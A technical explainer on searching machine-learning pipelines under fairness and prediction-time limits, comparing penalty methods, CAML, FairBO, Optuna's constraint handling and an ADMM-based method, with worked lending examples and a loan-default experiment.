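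Published charts often add training and prediction time together. *TabPFN-3* (2026) and its successor, *TabPFN-3.5*, both report this total per 1,000 rows. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5 beats AutoGluon's most accurate commercial preset by 130 Elo points in a fifth of the combined time. A model that trains for nine seconds and predicts for one has the same total as a model that trains for one and predicts for nine, so someone with a limit on prediction time needs the two figures separately. TabArena's leaderboard provides both.

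Even with training time set aside, the comparison depends on the number of rows. On large training sets, TabPFN-3.5 is up to twice as slow as TabPFN-3 when both process the training data from scratch and predict 1,024 rows. When the training data has already been processed and there is only one row to predict, the two take the same time. Prior Labs explains that the speed of a single prediction is limited by how fast the machine can move the model's weights and the stored results of that processing through memory, and the stored results are about the same size for both models.

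*Seldon TFM family* (November 2026) compares Elo with prediction time alone. Its model Seldon ranked fourth of TabArena's 109 entries, 94 points behind LimiX-2-1016, and the smaller Seldon-Mini ranked seventh. Both are on the overall Pareto front, meaning that no other entry is at least as good on both measures and better on one. On regression tasks, however, the model Inpriora predicts faster and more accurately than Seldon.

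Older kinds of model remain competitive when time is short. *TabPrep* (2026) reports that LightGBM, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, is on the Pareto front for medium-sized datasets at every tuning budget. It also describes a tuned foundation model, which handles 30,000 rows a minute, as practical for most tabular tasks. That throughput averages 2 ms per row, but it doesn't show whether the model could return a prediction for a single applicant within 10 ms.

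## How can a search respect limits it can check only by training a model?

Limits on fairness and prediction time are black-box constraints, so a search will inevitably train some pipelines that break them. Those failures help show which settings are likely to pass. A search can use this information by lowering the score of pipelines that break a limit, ranking every feasible pipeline above every infeasible one, or predicting the chance that an untrained pipeline will pass. It can also use past searches to exclude unpromising kinds of model from the start. Some systems combine several of these methods.

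### Subtracting a penalty

The simplest method subtracts a penalty from the score of a pipeline that breaks a limit. If the objective is AUROC, the search maximises

$$\text{AUROC} - w \sum_i \max\left(0, \frac{g_i - \varepsilon_i}{\varepsilon_i}\right)$$

The weight $w$ sets how heavily the search penalizes breaking a limit. Dividing each miss by its limit $\varepsilon_i$ puts milliseconds and approval rates on a common scale. In the lending example, pipeline A takes 45 ms against a limit of 10 ms, a miss of 3.5, and has a gap of 0.11 against a limit of 0.05, a miss of 1.2. Its total is 4.7, compared with 1.6 for B, 0.2 for C and 0 for D. A pipeline gets no credit for being well inside a limit. This fits the purpose of a limit, since an application may need no further improvement once fairness reaches the required value, as Karl, Pielok and colleagues (2022) point out in *Multi-Objective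 Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*.

The winner depends on the weight:

| Weight | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.771 | 0.767 | 0.760 | 0.740 | A |
| 0.005 | 0.757 | 0.762 | 0.759 | 0.740 | B |
| 0.05 | 0.545 | 0.690 | 0.750 | 0.740 | C |
| 0.2 | −0.160 | 0.450 | 0.720 | 0.740 | D |

D, the only feasible pipeline, ranks first only if the weight is above 0.1. The engineers can calculate this threshold here because they already have all four results, but they would have to choose the weight before the search.

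Even a weight of 0.2 does not guarantee that the winning pipeline meets the limits. A pipeline with an AUROC of 0.775 and a gap of 0.051 would lose only 0.004 to the penalty and easily beat D. Whatever the weight, a pipeline that misses a limit by a small enough margin can win if it is more accurate than the feasible ones. The engineers can prevent this by using the penalised score only to guide the search and picking the final pipeline from the feasible ones. The weight still matters, because if it is too low, most runs go to pipelines like A and B.

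A huge penalty causes a different problem, because it makes the score drop suddenly at the edge of the feasible region. Gelbart, Snoek and Adams tried one as a baseline in *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints*, giving every setting that broke a limit the worst possible score. Their surrogate model had trouble fitting the drop because it assumed that similar settings have similar scores. In their test on a topic model, which sorts the words of a document collection into themes, a search that modelled the limit separately did significantly better. Giving every failure the same score also hides the difference between a near miss like C and a pipeline that misses by as much as A.

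Some methods, such as the ADMM framework of Liu and colleagues, adjust the penalty for a violation as the search proceeds instead of fixing it in advance.

### Putting feasibility first

CAML, the system that Neutatz and colleagues built, does without a weight. It maximises

$$-\sum_i \Delta_i + \Big[\sum_i \Delta_i = 0\Big] \cdot \text{BA}$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is how far a pipeline misses limit $i$, and BA is balanced accuracy. The square bracket equals 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise. Infeasible pipelines therefore always score below zero, while feasible ones score zero or higher. With AUROC in place of balanced accuracy and each miss measured as a share of its limit, the lending pipelines would score −4.7 for A, −1.6 for B, −0.2 for C and 0.74 for D. This is the reverse of their order by AUROC.

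The drawback of this guarantee is that accuracy does not affect a pipeline's rank until the pipeline is feasible. A model that scores applicants at random but has a gap of 0.055 would rank above C, whose gap is 0.06. The choice of units also affects the ranking, because the formula adds the distances. If the engineers measure time in seconds, A misses the time limit by 0.035 and the fairness limit by 0.06, so the two add similar amounts to the total. If they measure it in milliseconds, A misses the time limit by 35, and the fairness distance hardly affects the total. Dividing each distance by its limit avoids this problem.

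The score also jumps at the edge of the feasible region, from just below zero to perhaps 0.74, which looks like the sudden drop that disrupted the surrogate in the 2014 experiment. The jump does no harm in CAML, which searches with the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) from the open-source tuning library Optuna. TPE splits the pipelines tried so far into a small good group and the rest, using only the order of their scores, not the size of the gaps between them. It then estimates how the settings in each group are distributed, and proposes settings that are common in the good group and rare in the other.

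Optuna's handling of limits produces the same order. Watanabe and Irie (2026), in *Optuna Constrained Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator Is a Joint Density Generalization of c-TPE*, explain that Optuna fills the good group with the best feasible trials and, if there are too few, adds the infeasible trials with the smallest total violation. For example, if the group has ten places and only six trials are feasible, the four infeasible trials with the smallest total violation fill the rest. Watanabe and Irie trace this ordering to a 2002 evolutionary algorithm and note that how well it works as a fallback in TPE is largely unexplored.

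Both orderings need a numerical measure of how far each pipeline misses a limit. The template that Neutatz and colleagues give for adding a new limit to CAML returns only true or false, so an engineer who follows it exactly would give the search no way to distinguish near misses from large ones.

### Weighing improvement by the chance of passing

A search can also use a separate surrogate model to predict the objective and each limit. The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process. For any untried settings, it gives a predicted value $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which is small near settings already tried and larger far from them.

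To choose what to train next, the search computes each candidate's expected improvement. Let $f$ be the candidate's loss, here 1 − AUROC, and $t$ the loss of the best feasible pipeline so far. Then

$$\text{EI} = \mathbb{E}[\max(0,\, t - f)] = \sigma\,\big(z\,\Phi(z) + \varphi(z)\big), \qquad z = \frac{t - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $\varphi$ its density. (The version printed by Perrone and colleagues has $\sigma^2$ in place of $\sigma$ and the opposite sign for $z$, so it is safer to implement the one above.)

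Suppose D is the best feasible pipeline, with an AUROC of 0.74, and the search is considering X and Y. The surrogate predicts an AUROC of 0.758 for X and 0.740 for Y, with a standard deviation of 0.02 for both. For X, $z$ is 0.9 and the expected improvement is 0.020. For Y, $z$ is 0 and the expected improvement is 0.008. Y's expected improvement is above zero even though its predicted AUROC is no better than D's, because Y may turn out better than predicted, and if it turns out worse, the lender still has D.

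The search then multiplies the expected improvement by the probability of meeting each limit:

$$a = \text{EI} \cdot \prod_i P(g_i \le \varepsilon_i), \qquad P(g_i \le \varepsilon_i) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

| Candidate | Expected improvement | Chance of meeting the fairness limit | Chance of meeting the time limit | Chance of meeting both | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
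| X | 0.020 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.0020 |
| Y | 0.008 | 0.80 | 0.875 | 0.70 | 0.0056 |

The search trains Y next. X has more than twice the expected improvement but would probably break a limit, and an infeasible pipeline counts as no improvement. Gardner, Kusner and colleagues (2014) derive the rule from this idea in *Bayesian Optimization with Inequality Constraints*. They multiply the improvement by an indicator that is 1 for a feasible pipeline and 0 for an infeasible one. If feasibility and improvement are independent, the expected value of this product is the expected improvement times the probability of feasibility.

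A Gaussian process can predict negative running times, which are impossible, so Gelbart and colleagues model the logarithm of running time. The fairness gap cannot be negative either, because it is an absolute value. With two groups, engineers could model the signed difference in approval rates and compute the probability that it lies between −0.05 and 0.05.

Gardner's and Gelbart's groups developed the method independently and both published it in 2014. According to *Predictive Entropy Search for Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints*, Schonlau and colleagues first proposed it in 1998. In a 2013 thesis, Snoek used it for simulations that crash.

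At the start, the search may not have found a feasible pipeline, in which case $t$ has no value. Gelbart and colleagues then drop the expected improvement and train the candidate with the highest predicted probability of meeting all the limits. The search doesn't get stuck in one region, because further trials there either find a feasible pipeline or lower the predicted probability until the search moves elsewhere.

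FairBO, the method of Perrone and colleagues, applies all this to fairness limits:

1. Train a few models with settings drawn at random or from a fixed list, and record the performance and fairness gap of each.
2. Fit one Gaussian process to the performance and another to the gap.
3. If no model so far is fair enough, choose the settings most likely to meet the limit. Otherwise, choose those with the highest expected improvement times probability.
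4. Train a model with those settings, measure it, refit both processes and go back to step 3 until the budget runs out.
5. Return the best model that met the limit.

When there are several limits, FairBO can either multiply the probabilities of meeting each one or merge the limits into a single pass-or-fail result. Merging avoids assuming that the limits are independent, but discards how far a model misses each limit.

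A constrained search can learn from infeasible trials. In one simulation by Gardner and colleagues, the feasible region was so small that none of 30 random trials fell inside it, and an ordinary Bayesian search landed there twice by accident. The constrained search used its infeasible trials to learn where the region was.

A good constrained search may even break limits more often than a random one. Gardner and colleagues also tuned an approximate form of nearest-neighbour search to be as fast as possible without losing accuracy, the reverse of the lender's problem. On an insurance dataset, 84% of the constrained search's trials were infeasible, compared with 74% of the random ones. Its best feasible setting still averaged an 18.6-fold speed-up, against 9.7-fold for random search, though its results varied widely between runs. The fastest settings lay close to the point where accuracy began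 to suffer, so the search had to keep testing settings near that point.

Measurements can be noisy, so a setting that meets a limit once may have done so by luck. Gelbart and colleagues let the user choose a minimum probability of meeting each limit, and used 0.95 in one experiment with three limits. If the three were independent, a setting that only just reached 0.95 on each would have an 86% chance of meeting them all.

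They also consider limits that a search can measure separately from the objective and with less computation. In that case, they first pick the settings, using the product above, and then make the measurement that gives the most information per unit of computation. They don't choose the measurement by expected improvement because, in unexplored regions, no single measurement can show an improvement, which depends on both AUROC and feasibility. In a pipeline search, the chosen measurement could be a quick timing on a small sample before any full evaluation.

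### What if the limits are not independent?

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that meeting one limit doesn't change the probability of meeting another. For X and Y, this assumption doesn't affect the choice. X's chance of meeting both limits is at most 0.20, its chance of meeting the harder one, so its score is at most 0.0040. Y fails one limit with probability 0.20 and the other with probability 0.125. Even if those failures never coincide, Y meets both limits with probability 0.675 and scores 0.0054.

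The independence assumption causes larger errors when several limits measure nearly the same thing, as several fairness definitions or overlapping age groups might. If a candidate has a 50% chance of meeting a limit and the user has in effect entered that limit five times, multiplying the probabilities gives about a 3% chance of meeting all five, when the true chance is still 50%.

Watanabe and Irie tested this with two versions of TPE. The independent version, c-TPE, models the objective and each limit separately and multiplies the results. The joint version, built into Optuna, makes a single split between good feasible trials and everything else. The task was to get as close as possible to the point (2, 2) while keeping both coordinates at or below zero. With one limit on each coordinate, the independent version did better. When Watanabe and Irie added many copies of the limit on $y$, the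 independent version concentrated on satisfying that limit and explored cautiously along $x$. The joint version behaved exactly as before, because copying a limit does not change which trials are feasible.

This was a toy problem with 50 trials, and Watanabe and Irie leave open which version is better in general. The joint version needs trials that meet all the limits, which may be rare when limits are tight, while the independent version can start learning from trials that each meet only one limit. The joint version also can't use a trial in which only some of the quantities were measured.

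Accuracy and feasibility may depend on each other too. A candidate might have an even chance of improving AUROC by 0.02 or not at all, and an even chance of meeting the limits. Under the product rule, its value is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. But the columns that would raise the AUROC might also widen the gap. If the candidate improves only when it breaks the limits, its true value is zero, and if it improves only when it meets them, its true value is 0.01, twice the estimate. Gardner and colleagues show how to compute the probability of meeting several related limits, but their formula still treats the objective as independent of those limits. Optuna's joint version doesn't assume that the limits are independent of each other or of the objective.

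### Learning from earlier searches what to leave out

A surrogate has to learn the limits from scratch in every search, which takes up a large share of a five-minute search. Neutatz and colleagues therefore had CAML learn from earlier searches on other datasets. Before a new search starts, a meta-model (a model trained on the results of other searches) picks which parts of the search space to include.

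The meta-model is a random forest that predicts how often a configuration of CAML will beat the default one. The researchers trained it on 6,915 examples, each combining a dataset, a set of limits and a configuration. A configuration specifies which of 302 hyperparameters to tune rather than leave at their defaults, which kinds of model to include, how much data to hold out for validation and whether to build ensembles. For each example, they ran CAML ten times with the configuration and, if any run found a feasible pipeline, ten more times with the default. About half of the examples were random, and the rest were those on which the forest's trees disagreed most.

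Neutatz and colleagues then used the meta-model to find 11,911 promising configurations for many different datasets and limits. This stage and the one before it each took two weeks. When a user supplies a dataset and limits, a second version of the meta-model ranks the stored configurations in under a second, and CAML searches with the top one. Finding a new configuration at that point would take over ten minutes, longer than many of CAML's searches.

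In five-minute searches with no limits on the pipeline, CAML tuned an average of 55 of the 302 hyperparameters. Adding a limit changed which models it considered. It included nearest neighbours in 72% of search spaces without a limit, but in only 20% with a limit on equal opportunity. Neutatz and colleagues suggest that nearest neighbours may amplify bias because it follows the majority among similar past cases. A limit on pipeline size cut the share of search spaces that included extremely randomised trees from 95% to 57%. When data had missing values and the user set a fairness limit, CAML filled the gaps only with the median, never with the mean, which is prone to bias.

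The meta-model predicts which configurations will beat the default. This rules out some kinds of model, but the meta-model does not directly estimate whether a kind of model can meet a limit. It also has less information about fairness than about speed. Neutatz and colleagues had only 17 extra training datasets that recorded sensitive attributes, and the meta-model's inputs don't describe those attributes. By the random forest's measure of how much it relies on each input, the prediction-time threshold mattered more than twice as much as the fairness threshold.

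Within the narrowed space, CAML still trains and measures every candidate and ranks it with the feasibility-first objective. A poor prediction by the meta-model can therefore waste time or exclude good pipelines from the search, but it can't make an infeasible pipeline count as feasible.

### Limits in general tuning tools

Software documentation often distinguishes hard constraints from soft ones. According to *Constraint Conditions*, by the software company Fixstars, the company's black-box optimiser allows hard constraints that can be written as a polynomial in the settings. Fixstars' *Constraint* describes a soft constraint as one that can be a penalty added to the objective. In this sense, a black-box constraint such as a limit on a fairness gap is always soft during the search, but a tool can still apply the limit strictly when it picks the pipeline to return.

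Optuna combines the two in this way. In version 5.0, released in 2026, engineers record a candidate's constraint values by calling `trial.set_constraint()` inside the function that trains and scores it. A value above zero means that the candidate breaks the limit, so the lender would record the gap minus 0.05 and the time minus 10 ms. During the search, Optuna uses these values only to steer its choice of candidates, but since version 4.0 it has guaranteed that the trial it reports as best satisfies the constraints. Users of earlier versions have to filter the results themselves.

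How the values steer the search depends on the sampler, the component that proposes candidates. The default sampler, TPE, uses the joint method. Another, GPSampler, uses Gaussian processes and assumes independence. According to Optuna's documentation, it adds the logarithm of the probability of feasibility to its score for the objective. When that score is the logarithm of expected improvement, this is equivalent to multiplying expected improvement by the probability of feasibility. c-TPE, which also assumes independence, is available as an add-on from OptunaHub. Optuna 5.0 warns users against running constrained searches with another sampler, CmaEsSampler.

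The same release also changed Optuna "to treat cases without constraints as feasible". Optuna could therefore count candidates as feasible when the user's code skips their fairness check, perhaps because a group is missing from the validation set.

Neutatz and colleagues list Spearmint and Facebook's experimentation platform Ax among the systems that accept arbitrary constraints in Bayesian optimisation. Optuna can also pass constraints to BoTorch, a library for Bayesian optimisation, through a separate sampler. AutoGluon 0.3.1 included FairBO's search method, and a tutorial by Perrone and colleagues uses it to tune a random forest on German credit data. The tutorial's code records the fairness gap minus the limit, which is the same convention as Optuna's.

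These are all tuning tools, so the engineers have to define the pipeline steps, the search space and the code that measures each limit.

### When nothing is feasible

A search can fail to find a feasible pipeline even when one exists. If 5% of the search space were feasible, 30 random trials would miss all of it about one time in five. However, Neutatz and colleagues report that on some of their test datasets, no pipeline could satisfy the strictest limits, such as a maximum size of 4,026 bytes.

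In either case, the search should return no pipeline for use and say that none met the limits, as AutoGluon does for its limit on prediction time. Returning the nearest miss as an ordinary result would be worse, because the user might deploy it without noticing that it breaks a limit. Returning a constant model has the same problem unless the software labels it as constant.

Near misses are still worth reporting separately. If the lender had set limits of 0.03 and 0.8 ms, even D would have failed. A useful report would then list D with its gap of 0.04 and time of 1 ms, along with the most accurate pipeline that meets the fairness limit and the most accurate one that meets the time limit. If some pipelines meet each limit but none meets both, the engineers know that the difficulty is meeting them together. If no pipeline comes close to the fairness limit at any speed, buying faster hardware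 won't help.

The engineers can then continue the search from the near misses or widen the search space. After a search with CAML, they should first restore the models the meta-model left out, since one of those might have passed. If this fails too, they can ask whoever set the limits whether to change them. The software shouldn't relax a limit on its own, because the lender would then get a pipeline that met a different requirement from the one it set.

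## How does the ADMM method split the constrained problem?

Bayesian optimisation with a Gaussian process works well for a handful of numerical settings, but poorly when it must choose algorithms and tune nearly a hundred settings at once. The method of Liu and colleagues therefore alternates between tuning the settings of one pipeline and trying other algorithms with those settings fixed. Both steps include the limits as a penalty whose weight changes after every round. These weights are the "multipliers" in ADMM, the alternating direction method of multipliers.

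### Turning the limits into equations

The vector $z$ represents the choice of algorithms, with one variable, either 0 or 1, for each option. In the constrained tests, the four steps had 37 options in total, so $z$ has 37 variables in four groups, and exactly one variable in each group must equal 1.

Some settings, such as the number of trees in a forest, must be whole numbers. The method represents each of them with two variables that must end up equal: a continuous one, $\tilde\theta$, which might be 137.4, and a whole-number one, $\delta$. The software rounds $\tilde\theta$ before training, so every trial uses a pipeline that can be trained, even while the two variables differ.

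Each limit $g \le \varepsilon$ becomes an equation with an extra variable $u$, known as slack:

$$g - \varepsilon + u = 0, \qquad 0 \le u \le \varepsilon$$

If the limit is 0.05 and the gap is 0.03, the equation holds with $u = 0.02$. If the gap is 0.06, $u$ would have to be −0.01, which is outside its range. The upper end of the range excludes nothing, because fairness gaps and prediction times can't be negative.

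The method then combines the loss and all these conditions into one score, the augmented Lagrangian. With $r_i = g_i - \varepsilon_i + u_i$ for the amount by which equation $i$ fails to hold, it is

$$L = f + \lambda^\top(\tilde\theta - \delta) + \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert\tilde\theta - \delta\rVert^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[\mu_i r_i + \frac{\rho}{2} r_i^2\right]$$

The multiplier $\mu_i$ acts as a penalty per unit of excess, and $\rho$ is a fixed weight on the square of the excess. The terms with $\lambda$ play the same role for the whole-number settings. The method keeps raising a limit's multiplier as long as the chosen pipeline breaks that limit, so the engineers don't have to guess the right weight beforehand.

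### One round of the search

Each round has four steps:

1. **Tune the settings.** With the algorithms fixed, Bayesian optimisation looks for settings, and values of $u$, that lower $L$. Only the settings of the chosen algorithms affect the loss. Of about 100 settings in total, that is always fewer than 15 and usually fewer than 10.
2. **Round the integers.** The method adds $\lambda/\rho$ to each stand-in and sets $\delta$ to the nearest permitted whole number. This takes no training.
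3. **Choose the algorithms.** With the settings and $u$ fixed, the method looks for the combination of switches that gives the lowest $L$.
4. **Update the multipliers.** It adds $\rho r_i$ to each $\mu_i$ and $\rho(\tilde\theta - \delta)$ to $\lambda$.

Trying all 6,776 combinations in step 3 would take too long, so Liu and colleagues treat it as a bandit problem, in which the goal is to find the best option while trying the others as little as possible. They use Thompson sampling, which keeps a probability distribution for each algorithm's success rate, starting as if the algorithm had already succeeded ten times and failed ten times. It draws a random value from each of the 37 distributions, selects the algorithm with the highest value in each group and trains the resulting pipeline.

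The method turns the pipeline's loss into a reward of 1 − loss/0.7, or zero if the loss is above 0.7. A loss of 0.28 gives a reward of 0.6, so the software records a success with probability 0.6 and a failure otherwise, for all four algorithms in the pipeline. The method therefore chooses good algorithms more often over time, but a poor early result doesn't rule one out. The bandit rates each algorithm separately, so it can't learn that a scaler helps only one kind of model. On five datasets, it did no better than random choice after many trials. After few trials, it was clearly better on two datasets and clearly worse on another.

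### How the multiplier changes the choice

Consider an invented case with only two pipelines, unrelated to those in the lending example. A has a loss of 0.25 and a fairness gap of 0.12. B has a loss of 0.27 and a gap of 0.04. The limit is 0.05, so only B is feasible. With $\rho = 1$ and $u = 0$, each pipeline's score is

$$f + \mu(g - 0.05) + \tfrac{1}{2}(g - 0.05)^2$$

| Round | μ | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
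|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2525 | 0.2701 | A |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.2574 | 0.2694 | A |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.2623 | 0.2687 | A |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.2672 | 0.2680 | A |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.2721 | 0.2673 | B |

A's gap exceeds the limit by 0.07, so $\mu$ rises by 0.07 each time the method chooses A. After four rounds, $\mu$ is high enough that the method chooses B. B's gap is 0.01 below the limit, so $\mu$ then falls by 0.01 a round. The two pipelines tie when $\mu$ reaches 0.22, and the method chooses A again in round 12, when $\mu$ is 0.21. After that, it chooses A once in every eight rounds. The average gap over those eight rounds equals the limit of 0.05, so the multiplier enforces the limit on average but not for each pipeline.

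The slack variable $u$ doesn't stop the cycle. B satisfies the equation exactly if $u = 0.01$, but step 1 picks that value only once $\mu$ has fallen to zero, and the method selects A long before that. The last round's pipeline may break the limit, so the software has to store the best feasible pipeline it has seen. For their constrained results, Liu and colleagues report the best loss of any pipeline that met the limits during the run.

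### One surrogate for all the limits

*ADMMBO* (Ariafar, Coll-Font and colleagues, 2019) also combines ADMM with Bayesian optimisation but splits the problem differently. It gives each limit its own copy of all the settings and requires the copies to agree in the end. One step searches for settings that have a low loss and are close to the current copies. A separate step for each limit then searches for settings that meet that limit and are close to the first step's result. Each step has its own surrogate, so three limits require four surrogates.

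Liu and colleagues need only one surrogate for tuning, however many limits there are. Training and measuring a pipeline gives its loss, fairness gap and prediction time together. The software puts these numbers into the formula for $L$, and the surrogate predicts the value of $L$. Each additional limit adds a term to the formula and another $u$ to the tuning step. This extra variable can be avoided, because the best $u$ for a measured pipeline is $\varepsilon - g - \mu/\rho$, or the nearest end of the allowed range if that value falls outside it.

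The saving in computation is probably small, since fitting a surrogate to a few hundred results usually takes much less time than training the pipelines. The single surrogate also loses information, because a poor predicted total could come from either low accuracy or a broken limit. Constrained expected improvement models the two separately.

The bigger advantage over ADMMBO is that each step has fewer settings to search. As Ram and colleagues point out, each of ADMMBO's steps has as many settings as the original problem. That is manageable when tuning a single model. Ariafar and colleagues tuned 11 settings of a neural network for recognising handwritten digits, with prediction time limited to 0.045 seconds per batch of 128. After 40 minutes, ADMMBO had a validation error of 0.05, compared with about 0.45 for the 2015 predictive entropy search method, which had led for roughly the first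 20 minutes. For a whole pipeline, every ADMMBO step would have to search about 100 settings.

ADMMBO, however, can measure each limit separately. Ariafar and colleagues note that one can time a neural network with arbitrary weights, before training it. In Liu and colleagues' method, every evaluation of $L$ requires the loss, so the pipeline must be trained first.

### Microseconds and fairness gaps in the same sum

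The formula adds squared excesses without regard to their units. With $\rho = 1$, exceeding the time limit by 5 µs adds 12.5 to a pipeline's loss, while exceeding the fairness limit by 0.05 adds 0.00125, one ten-thousandth as much. Since the loss is between 0 and 1, the time limit dominates from the start, and the fairness limit has almost no effect until its multiplier has grown.

The penalty for exceeding a limit can take many rounds to grow large enough to change which pipeline the method chooses. Suppose one pipeline is 0.05 over the fairness limit and its loss is 0.02 lower than that of another pipeline exactly at the limit. The method would choose the first pipeline for eight rounds before the penalty outweighed its lower loss. In one version of the method, the tuning step runs 16 trials in the first round, 32 in the second, and so on, so eight rounds take 576 tuning trials, plus the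 trials for choosing algorithms. A one-hour search may not complete eight rounds.

Liu and colleagues state their time limits in microseconds, set $\rho$ to 1 and do not describe any rescaling. They tested values of $\rho$ from 0.001 to 10 on the loan data and found little difference, but that test appears to have had no limit on fairness or time. If so, $\rho$ affected only the whole-number settings.

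Taken literally, the formula also penalises some pipelines that meet the time limit. Suppose the limit is 10 µs and the current pipeline takes 4 µs, so the tuning step sets the slack to $u = 6$. Step 3 keeps that value while it tries other algorithms. A candidate that takes 9 µs is feasible, but 9 − 10 + 6 = 5, so it receives the same penalty of 12.5 as a pipeline 5 µs over the limit would with no slack. If the bandit also kept its ceiling of 0.7, it would give both a reward of zero. The constrained search still beat filtering in the loan experiment, so either the code differed from the formula or the extra penalty harmed the search less than this example suggests.

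Both faults are easy to fix. The software can work out the best $u$ for each candidate instead of keeping the old one, and it can divide each limit's equation by $\varepsilon$ (or by some other scale if the limit is zero). With a time limit of 10 µs, being 5 µs over would then add 0.125 to the loss. In the example with two pipelines, A's excess of 0.07 would become 1.4 and add 0.98 to its loss, so B would win in the first round and in every later one. ADMMBO avoids the problem by adding the same penalty for any violation, but this discards information about the violation's size.

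### No guarantee of reaching the best pipeline

Liu, Ram and colleagues (2020), in *Automating machine learning with a joint selection framework*, describe ADMM as an algorithm for convex problems, which are roughly those shaped like a single bowl, where moving downhill always leads to the lowest point. Choosing between algorithms is not a convex problem. They acknowledge that proofs of convergence for ADMM rest on assumptions such as convexity or smoothness, which pipeline search violates, but they knew of no such proof for the rival methods either. *Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers for nonlinear constrained convex problems* (2026) allows more complicated constraints but still requires a convex problem, so it doesn't cover pipeline search either.

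Alternating can also miss good pipelines because when step 3 first tries a new model, such as a random forest, it compares the untuned model with a pipeline that step 1 has just tuned. A forest that would win after tuning may look poor and rarely get another trial. In *Efficient End-to-End AutoML via Scalable Search Space Decomposition*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2022) make the general point that alternating between two parts of a search space cannot converge to the best solution if the parts depend strongly on each other. Their system, VolcanoML, first separates the search by model, then alternates between data preparation and tuning within each one. This did better than the four other ways they tried of dividing the space, but they did not test the ADMM split.

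### Results without limits, and later work

Liu and colleagues first tested the split without limits on fairness or prediction time. They compared it with Auto-sklearn, TPOT and random search on 30 datasets, with ten one-hour runs of each. ADMM had the best average validation loss on 15 datasets, TPOT on 8, Auto-sklearn on 6 and random search on 3; the total exceeds 30, presumably because of ties. (The paper's introduction swaps the figures for TPOT and Auto-sklearn.) To compare the search methods alone, they switched off two of Auto-sklearn's main features, ensembles and learning from earlier datasets, so the result doesn't show that ADMM would beat Auto-sklearn as people normally use it.

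They also compared ADMM with a single Bayesian optimisation over all algorithms and settings at once, on eight datasets. ADMM with the bandit reached the joint search's final loss 4 to 153 times faster. On the dataset with the largest speed-up, it took about 24 seconds to match an hour of joint search. By the end of the hour, its loss was 56% lower than the joint search's on that dataset, but only 0 to 9% lower on the other seven. Using Bayesian optimisation for both steps gave smaller speed-ups, of 2 to 25 times, but a lower final loss on six of the eight datasets. A Gaussian process over so many variables is a weak baseline, so these figures are better evidence for splitting the problem than for ADMM in particular.

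In the main follow-up, from 2020, Ram and colleagues from the same team showed that the search improves faster if each tuning step starts from the results of earlier ones. They tested this on an artificial objective that takes almost no time to compute. They also proposed combining ADMM with automated planning, so that the search could change the order and number of steps in a pipeline as well as their contents.

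No other group seems to have published an extension of the constrained method. Li and colleagues cite the ADMM split as related work but build VolcanoML from other components. They mention constraints only as a possible future direction. Tuning tools that now accept black-box limits, such as Optuna, handle them differently.

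## Does searching under limits find better pipelines than checking afterwards?

Checking afterwards works only if the unconstrained search happens to train some good feasible pipelines, which depends largely on how rare they are. If 2% of candidates are feasible, 200 random trials yield four feasible pipelines on average. At 0.5%, the average is one, and there is a 37% chance of finding none.

| Share of candidates that are feasible | Average number in 200 random trials | Chance of none |
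|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | almost zero |
| 2% | 4 | 2% |
| 0.5% | 1 | 37% |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 82% |

A search for accuracy doesn't pick pipelines at random, so the share of its pipelines that meet the limits can be higher or lower than this. It will be lower if accurate pipelines tend to break the limits, as large ensembles tend to do when prediction time is limited.

Each additional feasible pipeline improves the best result by less, on average. Suppose the AUROCs of feasible pipelines range evenly from 0.70 to 0.76. A single random one would average 0.730, the best of four 0.748, the best of 20 0.757 and the best of 60 0.759. A constrained search that trains 60 feasible pipelines therefore gains 0.029 over an unconstrained search that finds one, but only 0.002 over an unconstrained search that finds 20. The real gain may be larger, because a constrained search also looks for the most accurate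 of the feasible pipelines. Still, constrained search should help most when limits are tight and the budget is small.

### The Home Credit experiment

Liu and colleagues made the most direct comparison, using data from Home Credit Default Risk, a public competition to predict loan defaults. They kept 10,000 rows and 24 columns, and ran their ADMM method for an hour at a time over 6,776 combinations of algorithms, with or without the limits. After each search without limits, they discarded the pipelines that broke a limit and kept the best remaining one. Both searches used the same method and options, so any difference between them comes from applying the limits during the search.

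They varied one limit at a time and held the other fixed:

| Limit varied | Prediction time | AUROC gap between age groups |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction time | 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 µs | 0.7 |
| Fairness | 10 µs | 0.05, 0.075, 0.1, 0.125 or 0.15 |

For each of these ten pairs of limits, they ran ten constrained searches and ten unconstrained ones, for a total of 200 hours of searching.

The constrained search did better throughout. Its best feasible pipeline had a lower loss, and a larger share of the pipelines it trained were feasible. Its advantage shrank as the limits loosened, as we would expect from the arithmetic above. Liu and colleagues published these results only as charts with logarithmic scales, so it is hard to tell how much AUROC the lender would gain.

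The tests that varied the prediction-time limit effectively tested only that limit, because hardly any pipeline exceeds the fairness limit, an AUROC gap of 0.7. The tests that varied the fairness limit also required every pipeline to predict within 10 µs, so a search without limits could have done badly in them because its pipelines were too slow, even if many were fair enough.

Loss is a better measure than the share of pipelines that are feasible. A high share shows that the limits influenced the search, but not that it found better pipelines. The search by Gardner and colleagues broke its limit more often than random search did and still found better settings.

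Measuring the losses on the same validation set that guided the search probably exaggerates the constrained search's lead. The constrained search picks its winner from more feasible pipelines, so the winning score is likely to owe more to luck. The fairness gaps are also noisy because the validation set has only about 130 cases of the rarer outcome, divided among five age groups.

This experiment also used only one dataset and one search method. Ram and colleagues describe the same experiment in their 2020 paper, so it is not a second confirmation.

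### FairBO against two free searches

Perrone and colleagues compared their constrained method, FairBO, with ordinary Bayesian optimisation and random search, which both ignore the fairness limit. They tuned random forests on three datasets: Adult (census data on income), German Credit (people classified as good or bad credit risks) and COMPAS (reoffending). The groups were men and women in the first two, and white people and everyone else in COMPAS. The rate of positive predictions could differ by at most 0.05 between the groups.

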